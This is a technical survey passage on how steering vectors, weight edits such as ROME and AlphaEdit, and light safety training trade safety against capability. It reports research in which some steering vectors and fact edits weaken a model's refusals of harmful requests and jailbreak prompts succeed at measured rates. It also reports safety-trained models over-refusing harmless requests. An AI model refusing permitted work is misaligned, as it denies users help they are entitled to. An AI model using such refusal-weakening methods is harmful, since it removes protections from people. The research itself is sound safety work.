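Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported an early test of steering on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers used dictionary learning instead of contrasting examples. Dictionary learning automatically finds directions in the activations, called features, that respond to recognisable topics. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and politics and varied the strength of each from −20 to 20.

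Accuracy on MMLU stayed close to its usual level at steering strengths between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell steeply beyond that. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, followed a similar pattern. This fits a drop in accuracy that grows with the square of the steering strength, since a drop of one point at 5 would become 16 points at 20. But the researchers estimated accuracy from only ten sampled answers per question, and the resulting noise, visible around zero, could hide a small drop that grows linearly with strength.

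Within the tolerable range, steering often had unintended effects. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Other features were more useful, such as one for multiple perspectives, which reduced the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7% with little effect on accuracy. Anthropic concluded that one cannot reliably predict the effects of steering a feature from the contexts in which it is active.

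*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used sparse autoencoder features to make Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, refuse more harmful requests. The model also refused more safe requests and scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a question on those tests, so refusals did not explain the lower scores.

### Steering only some tokens

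Recent work confirms that useful steering strengths can lie outside the range where capabilities barely drop. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) instructed Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. Adding the same vector to the activations at every token restored much of the good behaviour, but the strengths that worked best also lowered scores on all three capability tests.

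They therefore tried steering only the tokens that needed it. Honest and dishonest responses form separate clusters of activations, so a simple classifier can draw a boundary between them. The version of the method that preserved capability best reflects an activation across the boundary if it lies on the dishonest side and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A token just over the boundary therefore gets only a small correction.

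Another version moves every activation on the wrong side of the boundary to a fixed target. When used to steer Llama toward honesty, it somewhat reduced the model's capability, because activations from ordinary test questions lay near the boundary or beyond it. It still raised Llama's score on MASK, an honesty test, from 53.6% to 81.2%, compared with 75.5% for the reflecting version. Selective steering avoids most of the capability loss without needing the change to be small, but only if the classifier correctly identifies when to steer.

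### Steering during training

Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning a model and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the model can fit the training data with less change to its weights towards that trait. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, compared this with ordinary steering after training. They taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, which raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more.

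Both methods brought hallucination back to its original level. Ordinary steering reduced accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU scores, while preventative steering kept accuracy at 79% and left MMLU scores almost unchanged. The assumption of symmetric noise fits poorly here. Stating a newly learned fact and inventing a fact both require a model to say something outside its original training data, so a vector that suppresses invention will probably suppress new facts too.

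Stable capability scores do not show that preventative steering leaves safety alone. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that encourages hallucination or sycophancy, adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within each series. With the hallucination vector at full strength, the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, changed far more:

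| Model | Without steering | At strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

This is a large and welcome side effect, although the models' tendency to hallucinate, the actual target, stayed at 70% or more. Much of the improvement may just undo damage from the hallucination data, since models trained on the sycophancy data complied with far fewer harmful requests. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, which differed between tests. On Llama, the HarmBench rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on another safety test fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be chance.

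### Vectors that weaken refusals

The assumption of symmetric noise fails most seriously for refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with vectors for traits not explicitly connected to refusing harmful requests. Some of the vectors made the models comply with more harmful requests, and others with fewer.

A trait's meaning often did little to predict which would happen. The overlap between its vector and the refusal direction (the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests) was a better predictor. In five of the six models, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly the vectors changed compliance. *Steering Externalities* (2026) likewise found that vectors learned from harmless examples to make a model more useful also weakened its refusals of harmful requests.

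Adding such a vector may reduce capability only to second order while reducing safety to first order, which reverses the hopeful argument. Changing the vector's direction can improve the trade-off, but making the vector smaller does not, because that reduces the harm and the intended effect in the same proportion.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, developed a way to remove the part of a steering vector that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They steered three models weakly, because the response is then close to linear and the harmful part is easier to isolate. They used optimisation to search for a single direction whose removal would restore refusals of harmful requests, keep the intended effect, and not cause refusals of harmless requests. Removing this direction returned harmful compliance to about its unsteered level or below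 and kept most of the intended effect. Removing the standard refusal direction helped much less, probably because refusal depends on several directions.

Nearly all of these measurements come from chat. Pinto (2026) points out in *Present but Rescaled* that researchers choose steering strengths almost entirely in single exchanges, although developers increasingly use the same models as agents that call tools. A strength that does little harm in a short conversation may do more over a long task.

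## Editing single facts or behaviours into the weights

Model editing changes a few weights once to correct a fact or alter a behaviour permanently, whereas steering has to run every time the model does. Each edit changes a tiny part of the model, so by the argument for small changes, it should reduce capability only slightly. This is usually true of a single edit, but hundreds or thousands in a row have left models unable to write a sentence.

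### A weight matrix as a store of facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and added noise to the subject's name so that the model tended to miss the answer. They then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring those in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name recovered much of the lost accuracy, mostly through the layers' feed-forward modules.

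A feed-forward module has two weight matrices. The first produces the key k, a list of numbers that represents the subject. The second, W, turns the key into a value Wk, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) finds a value v\* that leads to the answer "Paris", then changes W so that the Space Needle's key produces v\*.

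Many changes to W would do this, and ROME uses the one that disturbs other keys least. Let r = v\* − Wk be the required change in output and Δ the change to W, so that Δk = r. The output for every other key kᵢ then changes by Δkᵢ. The damage is the sum of the squares of these changes, which equals the trace of ΔCΔᵀ, where C = Σkᵢkᵢᵀ is the (uncentred) covariance of the keys. The damage has no first-order term in Δ, because it is zero at Δ = 0 and never negative.

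Each row d of Δ adds dᵀCd to the damage and must satisfy d·k = rⱼ, where rⱼ is the matching entry of r. At the minimum, the slope 2Cd is parallel to k, so d is a multiple of C⁻¹k, and the constraint fixes the multiple. Stacking the rows gives

Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

and putting this into the trace gives

damage = ‖r‖² / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Suppose keys have only two components, with C equal to 100 for a common direction and 1 for a rare one. For the key k = (0.6, 0.8) and an r of length 1, the obvious edit, which changes W along k, does damage of 36.6. ROME's edit changes W almost entirely along the rare direction and does damage of 1.6. If the key lay wholly in the common direction, the edit could not avoid that direction, and the damage would be 100.

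The damage is quadratic in r, but an editor can't make r tiny, because the edit has to change the model's answer. If the answer changes only when the output has moved 80% of the way to v\*, moving it 79% of the way does 62% of the damage of a full move, and the model still places the Space Needle in Seattle. The formula also measures changes in one layer's outputs rather than lost capability. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text, so the formula provides little information about damage to keys that seldom occur there.

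MEMIT, a successor from the same group, spreads each edit over several layers. If five layers each supply a fifth of r, each does a twenty-fifth of the damage of a single-layer edit, for a total of one fifth. This assumes that the layers' contributions add up and that damage in one layer doesn't worsen damage in another. MEMIT also replaces the strict requirement Δk = r with a penalty of λ times the damage. A single edit then achieves only the fraction q/(λ + q) of the required change, where q = kᵀC⁻¹k. A larger λ protects other facts better but makes the edit more likely to fail.

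### How damage accumulates

For two edits, the combined damage is the sum of the separate damages plus twice the trace of Δ₁CΔ₂ᵀ. With ROME's formula, this trace is proportional to

(r₁·r₂)(k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂)

It vanishes if the two edits write unrelated values or if their keys are unrelated (after weighting by C⁻¹). If n edits each do damage of ε² and all such terms vanish, the total is nε². If the edits all point the same way, it is n²ε². If each pair overlaps by a share ρ, it is nε²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ε = 0.01:

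| Edits | Unrelated | 1% overlap | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 101 | 10,000 |

The number of corrected facts grows only in proportion to n. If the edits are unrelated, the ratio of benefit to damage therefore stays the same however many are made, but even a 1% overlap makes it a hundred times worse by the ten-thousandth edit. Tests on one edit, or on a hundred, would hardly reveal the overlap.

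### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter open model GPT-J one fact at a time. The facts came from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements that researchers use because an unedited model is unlikely to give them as answers. At first ROME succeeded on almost every new fact, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits, changed its answers about unrelated subjects and got worse at language tasks. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, it abruptly lost nearly all of these abilities. With MEMIT, GPT-J collapsed after about 1,400 edits and forgot roughly a third as many edited facts as with ROME.

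The gradual phase looks like accumulating damage, since the edited layer drifted steadily away from its original weights. Single edits caused the sudden phase. When Gupta and colleagues applied the last edit before a ROME collapse to an unedited model, that edit alone disabled the model. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched CounterFact for single edits that break a model. Using ROME to edit any one of 77 facts broke GPT-2 XL, and the same was true of 85 facts for GPT-J and 21 for Llama 2 7B. The worst edit raised GPT-J's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) from 50 to 184,000. GPT-J's score on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physics, fell from 75% to 52%, barely better than guessing. A sequence of 107 ordinary ROME edits raised Llama 2's perplexity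 only from 37.25 to 37.5.

*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) and *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) independently traced the collapses to ROME's code. To make an edit work in many contexts, ROME averages the subject's key over random opening phrases. The code used this average in some parts of the formula and the key for the bare prompt in others. In the correct formula the denominator is kᵀC⁻¹k, which is always positive, but with two different keys it can be close to zero. In GPT-2 XL the denominator averaged 9.6 for normal edits and 0.04 for those that broke the model. Dividing by a number 240 times smaller makes the edit 240 times larger, and because damage grows with the square of the edit's size, it becomes about 58,000 times larger.

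The two keys differed so much because the subject was nearly always the first token of the prompt, and GPT-2 XL and GPT-J represent first tokens very differently from later ones. Using the averaged key throughout brought the worst perplexity on GPT-2 XL down from 26,085 to 71, close to the original 69. But only 5% of those edits worked, because the test prompts still began with the subject. When Yang and colleagues put a random phrase in front of those prompts, all of the edits worked.

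A bug had turned small edits into huge ones, so the calculus had not failed in these cases. Fixing the bug removed the sudden collapse but not the gradual decline. Gupta and colleagues applied the corrected ROME to 5,000 facts in GPT-J. When they made each edit on a fresh model, 81% of related facts about other subjects survived, compared with only 60% when they made all 5,000 edits in sequence, even though 98% of those edits still held. The researchers describe the gradual decline as an inherent limitation of ROME.

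### Null-space projection

If the harm from a change is ½hε², it is zero in directions where the curvature h is zero. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts edits to such directions by multiplying each edit Δ by a projection matrix P that removes every direction the protected keys use. If K₀ holds those keys, PK₀ = 0, so ΔPK₀ = 0 and the layer's outputs for them stay exactly the same, however large the edit. Any number of edits could then accumulate without harm. Some safety training methods use the same projection.

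After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, 98.9% of the edits held with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. However, the share of related facts that were intact fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. An exact guarantee covering those facts would have kept the share at 89.5%.

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, found that this happens because AlphaEdit treats directions with curvature below a small cut-off (Fang and colleagues used 0.01) as if they had none. Real keys have some component in every direction, so the curvature is never exactly zero. Each edit therefore disturbs the protected outputs slightly, and over 2,000 edits the disturbance grew, often beyond MEMIT's. A tiny curvature keeps the damage from one edit small, but a thousand equal edits in the same direction do a million times as much damage as one, whatever the curvature.

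*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that projection can also weaken the edit when the subject's key lies mostly in protected directions. If only a tenth of the key's length remains after projection, the weights must change ten times as much to produce the same r. A higher cut-off keeps more of the key but protects fewer directions.

### Limits on the growth of the weights

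Another remedy is to shrink every edit, for example by zeroing its smallest entries, as the RECT method does. Halving the size of each edit quarters the damage it does, but if the edits point in the same direction, twice as many will do as much damage as before. A halved edit also may not change the model's answer. Liu and colleagues found that doubling MEMIT's penalty and using RECT each slowed the growth of the weights, but notably fewer edits succeeded.

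Changing the direction of later edits works better. A history-aware editor adds the keys of all past edits to C, which penalises changes in directions already in use. Liu and colleagues proved that this reduces the total weight change if no edits oppose each other. Fewer edits succeeded when the same number of random keys was added instead, so the benefit came from avoiding past edits, not just from a stronger penalty.

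A later paper from the same group explains how much each approach can achieve. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, bound the growth of the weights over t edits:

- If the editor ignores past edits, each one can add the same amount, so the weights can grow in proportion to t. The damage can then grow with t², as for edits in the same direction.
- If the editor adds past keys to C, then C grows in proportion to t and the t-th edit shrinks like 1/t. The sum of 1 + ½ + ⅓ and so on grows like log t.
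- If the editor computes all t edits together, both the total required change and C grow in proportion to t. Their ratio, which sets the size of the weight change, stays below a constant.

Facts arrive over time, so nobody can compute all the edits together in advance. Liu and colleagues derived an update that revises earlier edits as it adds each new one, so the weights always match those from computing all the edits so far together. They compared the approaches on four models with 10,000 edits, made one at a time. On Llama 3 8B, ordinary sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 edits. RECT and three similar limits, applied to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores past edits, delayed its failure by only a few hundred edits.

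With the new update, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3% of its 10,000 edits. Its MMLU score fell only from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. But only 49% of the edits held when Liu and colleagues rephrased the prompt. The weights also kept growing within the bound, and their norm in the most affected layer rose from 170 to 212 between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. The bound assumes that keys and required changes stay limited in size, but near a collapse they grow along with the weights, and each edit makes the next one larger.

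Other recent methods protect particular parts of the weights. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, found that repeated edits gradually disrupt each weight matrix's dominant singular directions, along which it amplifies its input most. Preserving those directions kept general abilities largely intact in tests of up to 20,000 edits. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) changes only a sparse set of components tied to each fact, and the edited models kept their MMLU and mathematics scores after 3,000 edits.

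### Curvature-aware editing

Null-space methods protect a layer's outputs, but some changes to those outputs have no effect on the model's answers. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the curvature of the loss. It fine-tunes the model on the new facts and removes from each training step the directions in which capability loss curves most steeply. The paper proves that, within one layer, the directions AlphaEdit permits are a subset of those that leave the loss flat, so CrispEdit can use more directions to make the edit.

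CrispEdit doesn't need the model to be at a stationary point, because it limits a Bregman divergence rather than the change in loss. This divergence is the change in loss minus the part that is linear in the model's outputs. Like KL divergence, it has zero value and zero slope at the starting weights, wherever training stopped. For a language model trained in the usual way, its curvature there is the Fisher matrix. Moving the weights in a direction with almost no curvature hardly changes the outputs, so it should also keep any leftover first-order increase in loss small. The full matrix is too large to store, so CrispEdit approximates each layer's part of it as a product of two small matrices.

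Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct and had it write full answers, which another model graded. Many earlier tests had supplied the beginning and length of the correct answer, which inflates scores. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the edits in this table come from a question-answering data set called ZsRE:

| Method | New facts, question-answering context | New facts, no context | MMLU | GSM8K |
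|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 2.1% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 9.9% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 52.7% | 45.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 69.5% | 76.0% |

CrispEdit's edits took about four minutes and AlphaEdit's took over seven hours. A sequential version of CrispEdit, which adds the curvature of past edits as it goes, scored 67.8% on MMLU and 74.0% on GSM8K. AlphaEdit did better on facts from recent changes to Wikidata. The model recalled 73.9% of them without context after AlphaEdit and 28.4% after CrispEdit, but AlphaEdit again lowered the capability scores.

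These results are the best support for the small-change argument in model editing. Editing three thousand facts hardly changed average capability because the edits were made in directions with low curvature, rather than just kept small. Ikram and colleagues estimated that curvature from Wikipedia text, and as few as 100 samples were enough to preserve the benchmark scores. Abilities that neither the samples nor the benchmarks covered could still have suffered.

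### Adding and subtracting task vectors

A developer can also edit a broad behaviour by adding or subtracting whole sets of weights. A task vector τ is a model's weights after fine-tuning on some task minus its weights before. Adding τ to the original weights reproduces the fine-tuned model, and adding a multiple of τ weakens or strengthens the effect of the fine-tuning. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced task vectors in 2022, fine-tuned a language model on toxic text, subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights, and obtained a model that wrote less toxic text.

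Subtraction works only if the behaviour responds almost linearly. Suppose that adding α times the vector changes a toxicity score by gα + ½cα². With g = 1.9 and c = 0.2, adding the whole vector raises the score by 2 and subtracting it lowers the score by 1.8. With g = 1 and c = 2, adding it also raises the score by 2, but subtracting it changes nothing because the two terms cancel. Subtracting half of it would lower the score by 0.25, so a smaller change can work where a larger one fails. The fine-tuned model has the same toxicity score in both cases, so a developer has to try the subtraction to find out which applies.

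If the original model is at a stationary point of the loss, subtracting a vector also harms capabilities only to second order, and to that order it does as much harm as adding the vector. To the same order, combining two vectors changes the loss by the sum of their separate effects plus τ₁ᵀHτ₂, where H is the loss's Hessian. The same kind of overlap accumulates between edits to facts, and it can be large even if the model's outputs are exactly linear in its weights. But in a linear model the vectors' effects on the outputs add up, so two vectors combine without interfering if they change the outputs for entirely different inputs. Adding two vectors gives the same result in either order, whereas training on two tasks in sequence usually doesn't.

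### Edits made for safety

Most editing research concerns facts. Ikram and colleagues mention removing harmful outputs only as a future use of CrispEdit. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL. It uses the last token of the phrase that describes an action, rather than a subject's name.

Behaviours fit the key-value picture less well than facts do. A fact about the Space Needle has one subject, but a model should refuse dangerous requests on many subjects. An editor could write a refusal for each key, but all those edits would write nearly the same value. The factor r₁·r₂ in the overlap would then be large for every pair, and only unrelated keys could stop the damage from growing with n². But keys for harmful requests are probably similar too. This similarity also helps, because the first few edits should already move similar requests towards refusal. An editor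 that measures the remaining r before each new edit can then make later edits smaller or skip them.

Edits to facts could also weaken refusals without anyone noticing. Curvature estimated from Wikipedia text contains almost no information about how a model responds to a request for a weapon, so the directions that control refusal may appear safe to change. Adding harmful requests and the model's refusals to the protected samples would be an easy precaution, since CrispEdit needs few samples.

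## What light safety training costs in capability

Most developers teach refusals by training rather than by editing. They briefly train a capable model on harmful requests paired with safe answers, and hope that it loses little capability. Any loss is called the alignment tax. Sun and colleagues count it as zero if the model reasons at least as well as before.

There is good reason to doubt that light safety training reduces capability only to second order. Even if pretraining, the long first stage of training on web text, ends at a minimum of the average loss, the model need not be at a stationary point for mathematics or coding. A small safety change can therefore cause a first-order drop in mathematical performance. Whether it does depends on its direction, because a change at right angles to the slope of mathematical performance has no first-order effect, and a change up the slope improves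 performance.

### The angle between safety and capability

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a theory in which safety and capability are directions in a model's activations at one layer. The unit vector v is the safety direction, and the unit vector c is the direction in which a capability score rises fastest. Safety training shifts the activations by δ, whose length is at most B, a budget that stands in for a limit on KL divergence. This shift changes safety by v·δ and capability by c·δ. The tax rate is τ = cos²α, where α is the angle between v and c.

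A shift of length B straight along v raises safety by B and changes capability by B cos α. With cos α = −0.2, capability falls by 0.2B. To avoid this loss, a developer can subtract from v its component along c and stretch the remainder back to length B. The safety gain is then B sin α, or

B√(1 − τ)

With τ = 0.04 this is 0.98B, so avoiding all first-order capability loss gives up only 2% of the safety gain.

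The price is low because v is already the best direction for safety. Turning away from it by a small angle φ reduces the safety gain by only about φ²/2 of its size, but changes capability in proportion to φ. This is the small-change argument again, except that safety is now at the optimum. It stops working when the required turn is large:

| Tax rate τ | Capability lost per unit of safety, going straight along v | Safety gain given up to avoid that loss |
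|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 2% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 68% |

With several capabilities, τ is the squared length of v's projection onto the space spanned by their directions. If those directions are at right angles, τ is the sum of the individual tax rates. Ten capabilities with a rate of 0.04 each give τ = 0.4, and protecting them all sacrifices 23% of the safety gain. Twenty-five such capabilities would leave no free direction.

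Safety training should overlap less with unrelated capabilities in larger models. Two random directions in d dimensions have an expected squared cosine of 1/d, so 100 capabilities unrelated to safety would add about 0.024 to τ in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Young expects other overlaps to persist at any size, because persuasive and manipulative writing use the same skills, and homework and weapons use the same chemistry. Measuring each task's tax rate across a family of models would show which overlaps shrink with size.

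The theory leaves out curvature, so "zero cost" means zero only to first order, and a capability loss of about ½hB² remains. It describes average behaviour near the starting model and takes the safety direction as given. The tax rate τ does not depend on the sign of cos α, so it is the same even when the cosine is positive and moving towards safety also improves capability. Young shows that several earlier experiments fit the theory but presents this "not as evidence", since any theory with an adjustable angle would fit them about as well.

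### Projecting out the capability directions

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied a projection of this kind to every step of reinforcement learning. They recorded the inputs to each weight matrix on 1,000 samples of common sense, mathematics and code. They then removed the part of each step that would noticeably change the matrix's outputs for those inputs, much as AlphaEdit does for facts. The remaining step cannot point away from safety, because its inner product with the original gradient equals its own squared length, but it can be very short.

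A classifier supplied the reward by judging whether each answer was safe. On HarmBench, the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while none of its seven capability scores dropped by more than 0.04 points. Llama 3 8B Instruct's attack success rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2%. Its largest capability loss was on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, where its win rate fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. Neither model lost more than 0.7 points on any mathematics or coding test, although Young suggests that the exceptions in these results were in those two areas.

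Models trained with the projection lost little capability, even though a visualisation showed their weights shifting further than under GRPO without it. Plain GRPO with no KL penalty also made the models safe, but greatly reduced their capability. A KL penalty with β = 0.1 prevented most of that loss, but also much of the safety gain. Changing the direction of the updates worked better than limiting their size. However, when Niu and colleagues raised the number of general samples from 500 to 2,000, capability improved and safety declined, as one would expect when the projection blocks more directions.

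*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes the gradients of a few capability losses instead. Its main experiments protected only two directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, with about 200 examples each. The researchers compared this with simpler remedies after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, on 10,000 safety examples. In these results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a higher StrongReject score means better resistance to harmful requests. SimpleQA tests factual recall, IFEval instruction following, and AdvGLUE language tasks with deliberately misleading wording:

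| Version | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 77.6 |
| Ordinary safety training | 90.5 | 0.8 | 57.3 | 69.5 |
| With projection | 87.4 | 3.6 | 63.0 | 69.7 |
| Averaged with the original weights | 66.7 | 2.2 | 61.7 | 73.8 |
| With LoRA | 95.5 | 0.7 | 51.4 | 69.8 |
| With 10,000 general examples added | 70.4 | 3.5 | 53.4 | 75.4 |

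Projection kept 93% of the safety gain on StrongReject and nearly all of the model's instruction-following ability. It barely helped on AdvGLUE, probably because neither protected direction covered the ability that benchmark measures.

The protection also wears off as the weights move. In a separate experiment with DPO, the model scored 3.35% on SimpleQA when the researchers recomputed the capability gradients every five steps, and 2.91% when they did so every ten. When they computed the gradients only once, the score was 1.50%, no better than the 1.57% without any projection. The likely reason is curvature, which gives capability new slopes as the weights move, and a projection computed at the start does not remove those. (The SimpleQA scores are all low, but the pattern is clear.)

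### Averaging the weights before and after

An older remedy is to take a weighted average of the model's weights before and after alignment. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. As RLHF raised the reward, translation and reading comprehension declined steadily, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined. The paper compared averaging with early stopping, LoRA, penalties on distance from the original weights, and several other methods. All of them reduced the capability losses but also lowered the reward, and averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every comparison. Averaging also beat mixing in pretraining text on two of three benchmarks, although the mix used up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data.

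In Young's linear theory, averaging a model's weights from before and after training cannot improve the ratio of benefit to capability loss, because it shrinks both in the same proportion. If the loss is second-order, averaging can improve the ratio, because half the change then causes a quarter of the loss. Lin and colleagues offer another explanation for why averaging can help, which is that the two models rely on partly different features and the average uses both. They found that averaging only the lower layers often improved both reward and capability, so they developed a version that averages each group of layers in a different proportion.

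Averaging is also a convenient test of the small-change argument, because it scales one change up or down without altering its direction. The scores in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* allow a rough version of that test. This table gives the share of each effect of supervised safety training that was left after averaging:

| Effect | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain on StrongReject | 48% | 51% |
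| Loss on IFEval | 37% | 33% |
| Loss on SimpleQA | 43% | 40% |
| Loss on AdvGLUE | 46% | 32% |

The losses should have shrunk to 23% for Qwen and 26% for Llama if the safety gain were first-order and the losses second-order, but only to 48% and 51% if both were first-order. All six losses fall between these predictions, so the capability loss from this training seems to be partly first-order and partly second-order. The split is approximate because test scores don't change perfectly smoothly with the weights, but a purely second-order loss looks unlikely.

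### LoRA and mixed training data

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, report that LoRA makes safety training nearly free. They fine-tuned three models on 4,000 prompts designed to get around refusals, each paired with a safe answer. WildJailbreak is a set of similar prompts, and this table gives the attack success rate on it:

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | MMLU | MATH-500 |
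|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| All weights | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| All weights | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| LoRA | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B, before | 56.7% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | 7.2% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

Random guessing on MMLU would score about 25%, so forgetting alone does not explain a score of 9%. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that models trained this way often refused harmless requests. This over-refusal is a threshold effect. The model may still be able to identify the right treatment for a disease, but it stops answering once its tendency to refuse passes a certain point.

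Mou and colleagues explain LoRA's success by showing that its changes lie mostly at right angles to the main directions of the original weight matrices. Mistral's scores on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, still fell by 5% to 6%. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* found LoRA much less reliable. With supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, Qwen's IFEval score fell from 64.3% to 51.9% with ordinary training and to 29.4% with LoRA. A low rank limits how many directions a change can use, but it doesn't limit the size of the change or its angle to a given capability. Different training settings could therefore explain why the two papers disagree.

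Developers also patch models repeatedly as people find new ways around their refusals. Mou and colleagues simulated this by dividing 15 types of attack into three groups and training on one group at a time. With LoRA, the attack success rate on Llama fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, 5.8% and then 1.5% over the three rounds, while MMLU accuracy stayed within a point of its starting value. With DPO on all the weights, MMLU accuracy fell from 54.5% to 53.3% and then 52.9% in the first two rounds, a total loss that seemed negligible, but it dropped to 44.7% in the third.

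The usual way to prevent over-refusal is to mix general examples into the safety data. Mou and colleagues varied the share of safety examples from 17% to 50% and found that larger shares made models safer but less capable. Among the sources of general examples, LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen answers, led to the largest safety gains and capability losses, while OpenOrca, a much larger collection, led to the smallest. A few percent of safety examples might be enough to teach basic refusals with little over-refusal, but Mou and colleagues did not test shares that low.

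Mixing general examples into the safety data can also fail to protect the ability a developer cares about. With three general examples for every safety example, Qwen scored 61.4% on MATH-500, barely above the 60.4% with safety examples alone. In the comparison of remedies for Qwen, adding 10,000 general examples removed almost half of the safety gain on StrongReject and made instruction following worse. Training also took about four hours, compared with three for projection and just under two for safety data alone.

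### Reasoning models

Safety training can also be costly for models that write out a long chain of thought. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on an instruction-trained Qwen model, on 1,000 safety examples for five passes. One set of examples had a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. The other, SafeChain, had long chains of thought. AIME and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions:

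| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |
| After short refusals | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |

Training on only a thousand short refusals cut the model's average reasoning score from 63.4% to 32.5% and left it worse on every test than the model it was built from. The examples all used the same fixed thought, and five passes over them probably taught the model to stop thinking early, which would hurt it on any problem that needs many steps.

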